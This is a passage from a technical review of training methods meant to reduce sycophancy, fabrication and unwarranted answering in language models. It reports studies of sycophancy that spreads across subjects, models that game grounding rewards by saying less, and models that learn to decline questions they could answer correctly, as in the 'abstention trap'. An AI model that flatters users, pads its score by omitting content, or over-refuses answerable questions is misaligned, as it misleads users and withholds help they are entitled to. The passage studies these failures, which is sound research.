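Researchers have also studied fine-tuning that makes a model more sycophantic, and found that the sycophancy carries over almost fully to other subjects. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, where a persona is a consistent pattern of behaviour such as sycophancy, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models on sycophantic answers to questions about law or medicine. They then asked the models for advice about finance, security and sport, and had another language model judge how many of the replies were sycophantic.

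For each model and training configuration they compared the rate in the trained subject with the rate in an untrained one. They put both rates on the probit scale, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. On that scale the points fell close to a straight line,

z(untrained subject) = α + β × z(trained subject),

and different models mostly shared the same line. For sycophancy it was close to the line on which the two rates are equal. If 70% of a model's answers about law were sycophantic, about 70% of its answers about sport would be as well. A line fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth with a median R² of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

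Mukherjee and colleagues ran the same experiment with unsafe advice, which spread less evenly. When they trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the slope β was 0.63 if they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated only the last three. Training the late layers therefore kept more of the unsafe behaviour within the subject used in training. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made hardly any difference, and the behaviour spread in full either way.

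This fits a smaller result from the work on consistency training. When Irpan and colleagues restricted activation consistency training to the second half of the layers in Gemma 2 2B, the model avoided the user's wrong answer on 60.0% of questions, compared with 64.0% when they trained every layer. They concluded that sycophancy is not confined to the later layers. There seems to be no narrow part of the network where training can either add sycophancy or reduce it.

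The experiments do not establish that removing sycophancy from legal advice would remove it from sports advice to the same degree, because they start by adding the behaviour. Sycophancy may plausibly spread more easily than its removal does. Agreeable language suits almost any request, and models already produce a good deal of it, so a little training may be enough to bring it out everywhere. Africa and Mani's arithmetic models, for example, became sycophantic after training only on examples in which the user was right. Removing sycophancy means reaching each situation that triggers it, and a rule such as "ignore the option the user prefers" covers only some of them.

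This experiment also varied the subject but not the form of the behaviour, since every test used requests for advice and measured the same excessive agreement. The same is true of the MMLU results and the first rows of the pruning table. In all of them the improvement shrank little when the subject changed, and the larger losses appeared when the pressure or the kind of sycophancy changed. A developer adding to a training set would therefore probably gain more by covering more forms of sycophancy than by covering more subjects.

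## Training against unsupported content in written answers

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, a program can immediately check whether it has adopted the user's wrong option. Fabrication in a long answer is much harder to detect, because a biography or a clinical note may contain dozens of claims that each have to be checked against a source. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one model-written biography, and that checking 505 of them cost about $2,000. Automatic checkers are cheaper but slow. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), one recent tool can take several minutes per answer. At three minutes each, checking one answer to each of 4,000 prompts one after another would take more than eight days, and reinforcement learning needs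 several answers to every prompt.

Researchers have therefore looked for training material that is easy to check, hoping the improvement carries over to material that is harder to check. The gains do extend to people and topics absent from training, but they are often smaller than the headline figures suggest, and part of the improvement comes from models saying less.

### Training on lists of names

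*Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2023) introduced SynTra, which trains a model on an artificial task and then uses that model on real ones. The study covered answers based on a supplied text.

In the artificial task, the prompt lists 100 random names and asks for the first five whose first name begins with a certain letter. Any name in the reply that is not on the list is a fabrication, and a simple program can find it. The researchers chose this task after first asking models to reverse the words of a sentence or interleave two sentences, because the models failed at those tasks in ways that did not look like fabrication. They used two 13-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Orca, both built on Meta's Llama. Before training, these gave the exact answer less than 1% of the time, and fewer than 17% of their replies used only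 names on the list.

SynTra trains an addition to the system prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A language model converts each token of its prompt into a vector, a list of 5,120 numbers in these models. The researchers appended ten extra vectors to the system prompt and adjusted those 51,200 numbers until the correct list of names became more probable. The vectors need not correspond to words, but they act on the model like an instruction. The researchers expected a learned instruction to carry over to other tasks better than a change to the whole model. As a comparison, they also retrained all the weights on the same data.

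Any narrow task has accidental features that a model might learn along with the intended lesson. To limit this, the researchers added 50,000 reference prompts, each with a question about a short passage, and trained the model to keep answering them as it had before. Training minimises

α × (loss on the names task) + (1 − α) × (loss on the reference prompts).

The names loss is high when the model finds the correct list improbable. The reference loss measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. With α = 1 the model learns only the names task, and with α = 0 it learns only to stay as it was. The mixed runs used 0.5. (The paper gives α = 0 for its names-only runs, but by its own formula that value should be 1.)

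The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 web searches with ten retrieved passages each, 852 questions about meeting transcripts, and 207 doctor-patient conversations that the models had to turn into clinical notes. GPT-4 judged the answers, and an answer with even one unsupported detail counted as a fabrication. The table gives the percentage of answers with fabricated content. The original models already had a system prompt telling them to use only the supplied text, so the table shows what training added to that instruction.

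| Model | What training changed | Training data | Web searches | Meetings | Clinical notes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Nothing (original) | – | 12.2 | 18.1 | 47.0 | 25.8 |
| | All weights | Names | 23.7 | 24.8 | 45.4 | 31.3 |
| | All weights | Names and reference | 19.6 | 28.0 | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| | System prompt | Names | 9.9 | 16.2 | 44.8 | 23.6 |
| | System prompt | Names and reference | 10.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 18.3 |
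| Vicuna | Nothing (original) | – | 26.2 | 31.4 | 50.2 | 35.9 |
| | All weights | Names | 51.3 | 56.9 | 66.3 | 58.2 |
| | All weights | Names and reference | 21.1 | 29.4 | 50.5 | 33.7 |
| | System prompt | Names | 26.2 | 35.7 | 83.1 | 48.3 |
| | System prompt | Names and reference | 24.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 |

With the trained system prompt and the reference data, Orca's average rate fell from 25.8% to 18.3% and Vicuna's from 35.9% to 33.4%. About four fifths of Orca's improvement came from clinical notes, which made up only a tenth of the test items. Its rate fell by 18.4 points on clinical notes, 2.3 on meetings and 1.7 on web searches. The fall on clinical notes is too large to be due to chance, but the other two are within the margin of error. If the average gave equal weight to each answer instead of each dataset, Orca's rate would have fallen from 18.1% to 14.5%.

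For Vicuna, all three changes are within the margin of error, and on meeting summaries the trained system prompt made the model slightly worse (31.4% to 33.3%). Jones and colleagues write that SynTra reduced fabrication for every task and model, but that holds only if one can choose between the trained system prompt and the retrained weights for each task. Vicuna's result may be weaker because Jones and colleagues chose the training settings on Orca and reused them for Vicuna.

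A model can also fabricate less by writing less, so the researchers counted the medical terms in the clinical notes. In Orca's notes, terms that did not appear in the conversation fell by 19%, while terms that did appear fell by only 1%, so Orca was not simply leaving things out. In Vicuna's notes the two figures were 32% and 15%, so some of its improvement probably came from writing less, which also removed real content.

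### Why narrow training can add fabrication

Retraining all the weights raised Orca's average rate of unsupported content to about 31%, with or without the reference data, and raised Vicuna's to 58.2% when the training used only the names task. On the names task itself, though, this method worked better than training the system prompt, so a developer who looked only at that task would have chosen the method that made real answers worse.

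Jones and colleagues suspected that the models had learned accidental features of the task, and they checked one, the line break. Correct answers in the names task never contain a line break, so a model can learn that line breaks go with wrong answers. But a clinical note needs them, because it has four sections with headings. After Orca's weights were retrained on the names task alone, the share of its clinical notes with line breaks fell from 88.4% to 16.9%. Vicuna more or less stopped writing clinical notes. Its share with line breaks fell from 83.1% to 22.7%, and the average number of medical terms from the conversation in its notes fell from 17.6 to 0.2.

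The reference data restored the line breaks in both models. It also lowered Vicuna's fabrication rate to 33.7%, but Orca's stayed at 31.5%. So the line break cannot be the whole explanation, and Orca may have learned other features that nobody measured. Training the system prompt leaves much less room for this kind of learning, since it adjusts only 51,200 numbers.

### Training on facts the model does not know

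Narrow training can also cause fabrication when its target answers contain facts that the model lacks. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, give the example of a model that has no information about a man named John Estes. If the training data includes a question about when he was born, with the answer 1987, the model may learn to supply a plausible year whenever someone asks about an unfamiliar person.

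Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. To measure what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collected 170 answers per question, and classed a fact as unknown if none was right. By this standard, 36% of the facts in their question set were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

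The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. If they trained until it had learned everything, accuracy on new questions fell, and it fell further the more unknown facts there were. The relationship was close to a straight line:

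accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the shares of the dataset made up of known and unknown facts that the model had learned so far. If half of the dataset is unknown, learning that half costs about 4 points. The accuracy they measured for such a dataset did fall by about that much, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The harm also extended to types of question left out of training. Gekhman and colleagues trained on 12 types, such as where a place is located, and held out another 7, such as who founded an organisation. The coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0 on the held-out types and −8.3 on the trained types, so more than a third of the harm carried over. In their most extreme run, which used only unknown facts, accuracy on facts that the original model had always got right fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training.

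Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model learns to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. Later experiments by Kaplan and colleagues found interference between similar names, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly disturbs facts the model already had. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which fits this second account better. Under either account, developers can stop training early, remove unknown facts from the data, or change the target answer to "I don't know", though this last remedy has complications of its own. Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short answers, and they note that long answers would need separate tests.

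Training a model on more accurate text can make its long answers less accurate. In a pilot experiment, *FLAME* (2024) fine-tuned a model on biographies that the model had written with the help of retrieved documents. These were more accurate than the biographies it wrote unaided, yet training on them produced a less accurate model than training on the unaided ones. Preference training that favored the retrieval-based biographies made the model fabricate even more. The model became more accurate when the researchers ranked its unaided biographies by accuracy and trained on that ranking.

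### Separating skill from knowledge

Liu and colleagues designed Prereq-Tune to teach a model to write biographies without also teaching it to invent facts. The method uses two add-on modules, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. The researchers first train a knowledge module on all the facts needed for the target biographies. They then freeze it and train a skill module to write the biographies with the knowledge module in place. Because the knowledge module already supplies the facts, the skill module doesn't need to learn to guess. Afterwards they discard the knowledge module and keep the skill module, which then relies on the facts stored in the original model.

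Using entirely fictitious facts makes a stricter form of training possible. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 invent people and then built several knowledge modules with different facts about each person. One module might hold only the birth year of a fictitious Avery Linwood, and another only her birthplace. The skill module has to write about the year when the first is in place and about the birthplace when the second is. A single memorised biography cannot match both modules, so the skill module has to use the facts currently available to the model. This would not work with real people, because the original model may already have learned the fact that a module leaves out.

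The experiments on biographies of real people used the base version of Llama 3 8B and an automatic tool called FActScore, which checked each claim against Wikipedia. After ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies, 32.7% of the model's claims were correct, with 20.8 claims per answer. After Prereq-Tune on fictitious people, 45.3% were correct, with 16.0 claims per answer. Both models made about 7 correct claims per biography, but the number of wrong claims fell from about 14 to 9. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same fictitious biographies, without the knowledge module, 15.4% of claims were correct. Prereq-Tune also raised accuracy from 69.9% to 74.4% on medical topics and from 46.4% to 47.9% on short factual questions.

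Fine-tuning only on people the model already knew was simpler and produced about two thirds of the gain on biographies, reaching 41.2%. But on medical topics, the same filtering did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

The best evidence that the skill module learned to rely on the model's knowledge comes from a test with conflicting facts. The researchers made two new knowledge modules that disagreed about the same fictitious people, for example on whether Mira Telka was an astrophysicist or an architect. Neither the people nor the modules had appeared in the skill module's training. With either knowledge module in place, the model gave that module's answer about 95% of the time. This is a fairly strong form of transfer, from invented facts to facts of any origin, but the test did not include a change of task. The researchers prepared separate training data for biographies, medical topics and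 short questions, so the results do not show whether a skill module trained on biographies would help with medical answers.

### Preference training for accurate answers

Tian and colleagues built preference training data without human fact-checkers. They had a model write several answers to the same request, such as a short biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, and GPT-3.5 split each answer into single claims. One version of the method used FActScore to check the claims against Wikipedia. The other used no outside source and scored claims by the model's consistency. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a language model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. In each pair of written answers, the one with the higher average score became the preferred answer for DPO.

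For biographies, they trained on 296 people and tested on 59 others. For medical conditions, they trained on 150 and tested on 50 others. The table gives the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer for Llama 2 7B. The models in the first three rows started from a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and those in the last two started from Meta's finished chat version.

| Model | Biographies, correct | Biographies, wrong | Medical, correct | Medical, wrong |
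|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Then DPO, Wikipedia scores | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| Then DPO, consistency scores | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |
| Chat version | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |
| Chat version, then DPO, Wikipedia scores | 19.94 | 4.06 | 9.38 | 5.25 |

Scoring against Wikipedia cut the wrong claims by half or more without reducing the correct ones. Human raters confirmed the gain for the older Llama 1, judging its biographies 58% accurate before DPO and 85% accurate after. The chat version, which is closer to the assistants people use, improved much less, and its medical errors barely changed.

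These tests all used new people and new medical conditions within a subject the model had trained on. Tian and colleagues did not report how a model trained on biographies answered medical questions, or the reverse. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) tested tuned models outside their training domain and found their performance unsatisfactory. It describes two ways this can happen. In under-alignment, the model has learned so little from the pairs that it answers new kinds of question much as it did before training. In over-alignment, it has learned accidental features of the pairs, as the SynTra models did with line breaks.

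### Tests on untrained subjects

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, offer one of the clearest tests of a new subject. They started from a flaw in ordinary DPO. The chosen answer is usually the more accurate of the two, but it still contains some false sentences, and DPO makes these more probable along with the rest. It also makes the true sentences in the rejected answer less probable. Since the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its sentences,

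log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)] = Σ log[π(sentence) / π₀(sentence)],

the researchers could leave individual sentences out of the sum. Mask-DPO leaves out the false sentences in the chosen answer and the true ones in the rejected answer.

After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 8,046 questions from a dataset called ANAH, its share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 77.5% on 177 ANAH questions about other topics. However, the model that judged this test had also labelled the training data. On the same questions, the model's score on FActScore, which was not used in training, rose from 19.4% to 25.6%.

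They then used FActScore to evaluate answers to 183 requests for biographies, which the training set did not contain. The table also includes Tian and colleagues' method, which Gu and colleagues applied to the same starting model. This tests the method on other material, which the original study did not do.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
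| Original | 16.83 | 31.57 | 30.3 |
| Tian and colleagues' method | 15.93 | 23.97 | 38.0 |
| Mask-DPO | 12.16 | 15.24 | 39.4 |

Mask-DPO raised the model's FActScore by about 30% of its original value on both ANAH and biographies, so the gain carried over in full. The gain came partly from shorter answers. Mask-DPO halved the number of wrong facts but also removed more than a quarter of the correct ones, or one correct fact for every 3.5 wrong ones. Tian and colleagues' method removed fewer errors but lost only one correct fact for every eight wrong ones. The two methods' scores differ by little more than a point, and a user who wants a full biography might well prefer the model trained with Tian and colleagues' method. Even after Mask-DPO, the biographies contained more wrong facts than correct ones.

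Gu and colleagues also found that, with the number of preference pairs held equal, adding topics to the training set helped more than adding questions about the same topics. The most useful training topics were those closest to the test topics in the model's own representations. The researchers suggest that a model tends to confuse neighbouring topics, and that training on one topic also makes its neighbours more distinct. If that is right, the benefit should shrink with distance from the training topics, so a developer should spread those topics widely. Sycophancy, by contrast, seems to depend less on the subject and more on the form of the pressure.

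More recent studies have looked for quicker ways to score long answers during reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards* (2026) takes its training signal from features inside the model. The trained model produced 10% fewer fabrications than the original on LongFact, a set of open questions that call for long answers, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces online searches with a checklist of facts prepared in advance and a model that judges truthfulness. It also separates two quantities that a single accuracy score runs together:

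precision = correct claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer,

recall = relevant facts the answer contains ÷ all relevant facts.

FActScore percentages measure only precision, so they need to be read alongside counts of correct facts. A model that writes one safe sentence has perfect precision but almost no recall. Newer benchmarks make recall easier to measure. For example, one of the four test sets in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) lists the facts that each answer should contain.

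### Rewards that count only errors

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, showed how strongly the choice of reward affects what a model leaves out. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and a Llama-based DeepSeek model, on 4,000 prompts, half with a document attached and half without. The simplest reward, which they call grounding, is 1 if the answer contains no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise. For a second reward, they had frontier models write a checklist of the points a good answer to each question should include. A third version combined the two:

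reward = 0.5 × grounding + 0.4 × checklist coverage + 0.1 × preference,

where the last term is 1 if a judge prefers the new answer to one written by the untrained model. The table shows the results on four benchmarks for supported answers, followed by two tests of other abilities. All figures are percentages except the number of claims.

| Model | Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
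|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| | Grounding only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| | Combined | 27.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 | 13.6 | 29.2 |
| | Checklist only | 9.7 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 15.9 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek 8B | Untrained | 20.6 | 36.4 | 19.4 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| | Grounding only | 51.2 | 16.3 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| | Combined | 38.2 | 46.1 | 17.8 | 9.5 | 5.8 |
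| | Checklist only | 14.9 | 52.8 | 34.5 | 9.2 | 5.6 |

Training on grounding alone about doubled the share of fully supported answers from both Qwen and DeepSeek, but the answers covered less of what the questions asked for. In early runs, DeepSeek's answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. With the combined reward, grounding improved less, but coverage held steady or improved. Compared with the untrained models, the combined reward raised the share of supported answers by only about 6 points for Qwen but nearly 18 for DeepSeek.

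The last two columns are the study's tests outside the training distribution. CL-bench scores answers against checklists for each task, and the creative-writing score is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's text to a fixed rival's. Training on grounding alone damaged these other abilities, and the combined reward avoided this. Neither test measures fabrication, so they do not show whether it fell on unfamiliar kinds of request.

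One of the four benchmarks asks for biographies with no document attached, and its share of fully supported answers stayed near zero under every reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited knowledge of the people, which the training did not increase. The measure may also be partly responsible, because a single unsupported sentence makes the whole answer fail. If an answer contains 16 claims and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, only about 19% of such answers will be free of errors. In the Mask-DPO study, training halved the number of wrong facts per biography, but about 15 remained, so nearly all of the biographies would have failed this test both before and after training.

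## Training models to decline questions they cannot answer

None of the methods described so far can make a model answer correctly when it does not have the answer, as with many of the people in Wang and colleagues' biography test. Abstention training, the second main approach to reducing fabrication, teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to such questions instead of guessing.

Training a model to decline questions it cannot answer works only if the model can recognise the limits of its own knowledge. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly. If it begins to decline half of all questions at random, its wrong answers fall to about 20, but its correct answers also fall to about 30. The drop in wrong answers looks like a large reduction in fabrication, even though the model has learned nothing about which questions it cannot answer. A model that recognised its limits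 would mostly decline the 40 questions it would otherwise get wrong.

### Measuring whether a model knows its limits

*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) proposed a score that takes both sides into account by comparing a model before and after training. The prudence score rises as the model declines more of the questions beyond its knowledge. The over-conservativeness score rises as it declines more of the questions it could originally answer, which is over-abstention. The two combine into

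honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness).

A model that declines every question scores 1 on both parts, so its honesty score is 0.5. A model that never declines scores 0 on both and also gets 0.5. So does a model that declines 40% of questions at random, whether or not it knows the answers. A model scores above 0.5 only if it declines unknown questions more often than known ones.

Researchers cannot easily count the questions a model declined but could have answered. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) explains that they can count the correct answers a model gives, but a declined question leaves no answer to check. They can instead check the answers the model gave before training, or force the trained model to answer.

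### Early recipes with supervised fine-tuning

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every training question once and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then built training targets from the correct answers, adding "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these targets taught the model to state its confidence after each answer. An unsure answer counts as declining.

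This method tests knowledge only roughly, because the model gets one attempt at each question. The labels also describe what the model knew before training, which may change during training. The "unsure" examples contain facts the model lacks, and training on such facts made Gekhman and colleagues' model less accurate. Later versions avoid this by using only "I don't know" as the target response.

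The R-Tuning paper tested transfer by training on half of the subjects in a dataset and testing on the other half. It measured how well the model's confidence ranked its answers, where 100 means that every right answer ranked above every wrong one. On new subjects, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. The largest model, LLaMA 13B, gained 13 and 10 points, but the two smaller models gained at most about 2 points and sometimes did worse (on factual questions, LLaMA 7B scored 74.6 with R-Tuning and 78.1 with ordinary fine-tuning). With R-Tuning, models also ranked their answers better on a sixth question set after training on five others. The paper concluded that declining is a general skill that carries over between tasks. But a ranking score does not measure how many questions the model declines, and that number mattered a great deal in later tests.

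### A reward with three outcomes

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers removes any habit a model already has of declining questions. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) names this side effect and provides a dataset for studying it, made up of math problems that look normal but have no answer. In some, a necessary number is missing or ambiguous. Others contradict how the world works, ask about an object the problem never mentions, or leave out the question itself. Like the lists of names in SynTra, the problems are artificial, and they can be used for both training and testing.

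Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, measured the same effect on factual questions. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Its correct answers rose from 22.7% to 28.6%, but it almost stopped declining to answer, and its wrong answers rose from 61.4% to 70.6%.

Their remedy was to separate declining from being wrong. TruthRL gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". Later studies let the last value vary, so call it r. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

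p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

Declining earns r, so it pays when r is greater than 2p − 1, which is the same as

p < (1 + r) / 2.

With r = −0.5, a model should decline only when its chance of being right is below 25%. The threshold rises to 50% with r = 0 and 65% with r = 0.3, so the developer can in principle set how cautious the model should be by choosing r.

The rule assumes that the model can tell how likely it is to be right. Suppose it cannot, so that it declines a share d of all questions regardless of difficulty, and that a is its average accuracy. Its average reward is then

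d × r + (1 − d) × (2a − 1).

This is a straight line in d, so its highest point is at one end. The best policy is to answer everything if a is above the threshold and to decline everything if a is below it. Declining only some questions makes sense only for a model that can tell its easy questions from its hard ones.

Wei, Yang and colleagues tested TruthRL on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives average percentages, and the model declined the remaining questions.

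| Model | Documents | Correct, before | Correct, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 22.7 | 18.6 | 61.4 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 32.1 | 31.0 | 53.1 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 38.6 | 37.6 | 46.5 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 37.7 | 44.4 | 54.1 | 18.8 |

These models declined selectively. Llama without documents gave up about one correct answer for every 30 wrong ones it avoided. The comparison with R-Tuning also favours TruthRL's reward. For Qwen without documents, R-Tuning produced 11.3% wrong answers, close to TruthRL's 12.9%, but only 9.8% correct answers, about half as many as TruthRL. The results table does not show which question sets also supplied training data, so it is weak evidence about transfer.

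### Answering everything or nothing on medical questions

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied r on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. It used the same +1 and −1 as TruthRL and set r between −0.5 and 0.3. The models were IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The table gives percentages on about 100 questions that were not in the training data.

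| r | Declining pays below | Granite, correct | Granite, wrong | Granite, declined | Qwen, correct | Qwen, wrong | Qwen, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

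Granite behaved much as the argument predicts for a model that can hardly tell its easy questions from its hard ones. Before training, it was right on 48% of the questions it attempted. After training, it answered nearly everything when the threshold was below 48%, declined most questions at 50% (r = 0), and declined all of them at 65%. It had some sense of its limits, since it was right on 15 of the 21 or so questions it still answered at r = 0, but that sample is very small. At r = −0.5 both models stopped declining, as expected, since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

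Qwen fell in between, declining 41% of questions at r = 0.3. Its wrong answers fell from 27.3% before training, when it already had the option to decline, to 10.3% after. Its correct answers fell by the same 17 points. Jha and colleagues emphasise a larger fall in wrong answers, from 32.5%, but that figure comes from a version that had no option to decline. If Qwen had declined at random, it would have lost more than two correct answers for each wrong one it avoided, so it had some ability to identify questions it would get wrong. But it still lost one correct answer for each wrong one it avoided, so a user who counts these equally gained nothing. Jha and colleagues conclude that values of r from about −0.25 to 0.3 reduce errors without severe loss of accuracy. This is plainly untrue for Granite at the upper end of the range, and for Qwen only r = 0.3 reduced errors noticeably.

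The method failed on open-ended mathematics problems, where the model writes its own answer. With r = −0.25, Granite's correct answers rose from 46% to 66%, but it never declined. It had declined only 0.03% of the time before training, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes produces. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned Granite on data in which a random 30% of the target answers were "I don't know", and applied reinforcement learning afterward. The resulting model declined 39% of problems, answered 35% correctly and got 26% wrong. Per hundred problems, it gave 31 fewer correct answers and 8 fewer wrong ones than the version that never declined. Results were even worse when the "I don't know" targets were chosen by R-Tuning's rule, with 21% correct and 34% wrong.

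### Why the size of the reward can have little effect

On other data, changing r did not affect the model's caution as the formula predicts. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on factual questions with several values of r. At r = −1, where declining is penalized as much as a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. At r = −0.9, the model should decline only when its chance of being right is below 5%, but the share of questions it answered dropped abruptly. Raising r further to 0 changed little. Their main experiments used r values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of the nine pairings of model and dataset, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points across these values.

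GRPO's reward normalization explains much of this. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others for the same question by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with four wrong answers and four that decline, the rewards are −1 and r, the average is (r − 1)/2 and the standard deviation is (r + 1)/2. Declining therefore scores +1 and a wrong answer scores −1 for any r above −1. The value of r also cancels out in groups that contain only correct answers and "I don't know", so it affects training only in groups that contain all three outcomes. Guessing on a four-option exam probably produces such groups fairly often, which may be why r had more effect on MedMCQA.

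In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that early in training, most of the groups of answers that influence declining contain only wrong answers and "I don't know". The model therefore learns to decline before it learns to answer better. With small training batches, Llama 3.1 8B soon declined every question. All the answers in a group then earned the same reward, so training could not improve the model further. The researchers call this the abstention trap.

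Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, showed that a similar collapse can occur without GRPO's division. Reinforcement learning usually includes an anchor, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which ought to prevent extreme changes. Let v be the model's inclination to answer, v₀ its inclination before training and σ the resulting probability that it answers. Each question pushes v by an amount proportional to

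σ(1 − σ) × [gain from answering − β(v − v₀)],

where β is the strength of the anchor. The factor σ(1 − σ) multiplies both the reward and the anchor. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. So as the model approaches total silence, the force that should pull it back fades too.

Che and colleagues identify three conditions under which a model stops answering even easy questions. Answering everything must lose reward on average, declining must be a separate action that the model can choose, and easy and hard questions must share the internal signal that governs the choice. Lost reward on the hard questions then also teaches the model to decline the easy ones. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a deliberately unfavourable mixture of easy and hard questions. In all three runs, the median probability of answering 500 easy questions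 that were not in the training set fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge and only learned to decline. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

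These collapses are consistent with TruthRL's good results. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's training questions may have been easy enough, or had enough supporting documents, that answering everything did not lose reward on average. The same reward can therefore work on one dataset and make the model stop answering on another.

### Caution in new subjects

The KARL study has some of the best evidence on transfer because its test sets differ clearly from its training set. Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 items from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search questions, and tested on general knowledge (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and multiple-choice school science (ARC). The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percent. The model declined the rest of the questions.

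| Training | NQ, correct | NQ, wrong | TriviaQA, correct | TriviaQA, wrong | BioASQ, correct | BioASQ, wrong | ARC, correct | ARC, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 71.6 | 27.1 | 55.8 | 43.9 | 81.7 | 18.0 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 18.4 | 55.4 | 8.7 | 27.9 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 1.9 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 61.4 | 6.3 | 39.0 | 4.0 | 71.9 | 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 67.9 | 8.6 | 57.7 | 9.5 | 80.0 | 10.9 |

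The tendency to decline carried over to every new subject, but the ability to decline the right questions carried over less well. The extreme case is R-Tuning on ARC, where the model declined 88% of the questions. Before training, it had answered 82% of those declined questions correctly, the same as its overall accuracy, so its choice of questions to decline was no better than random. Wrong answers fell from 18% to 2% only because the model answered fewer questions. This version of R-Tuning used "I don't know" as the whole target answer.

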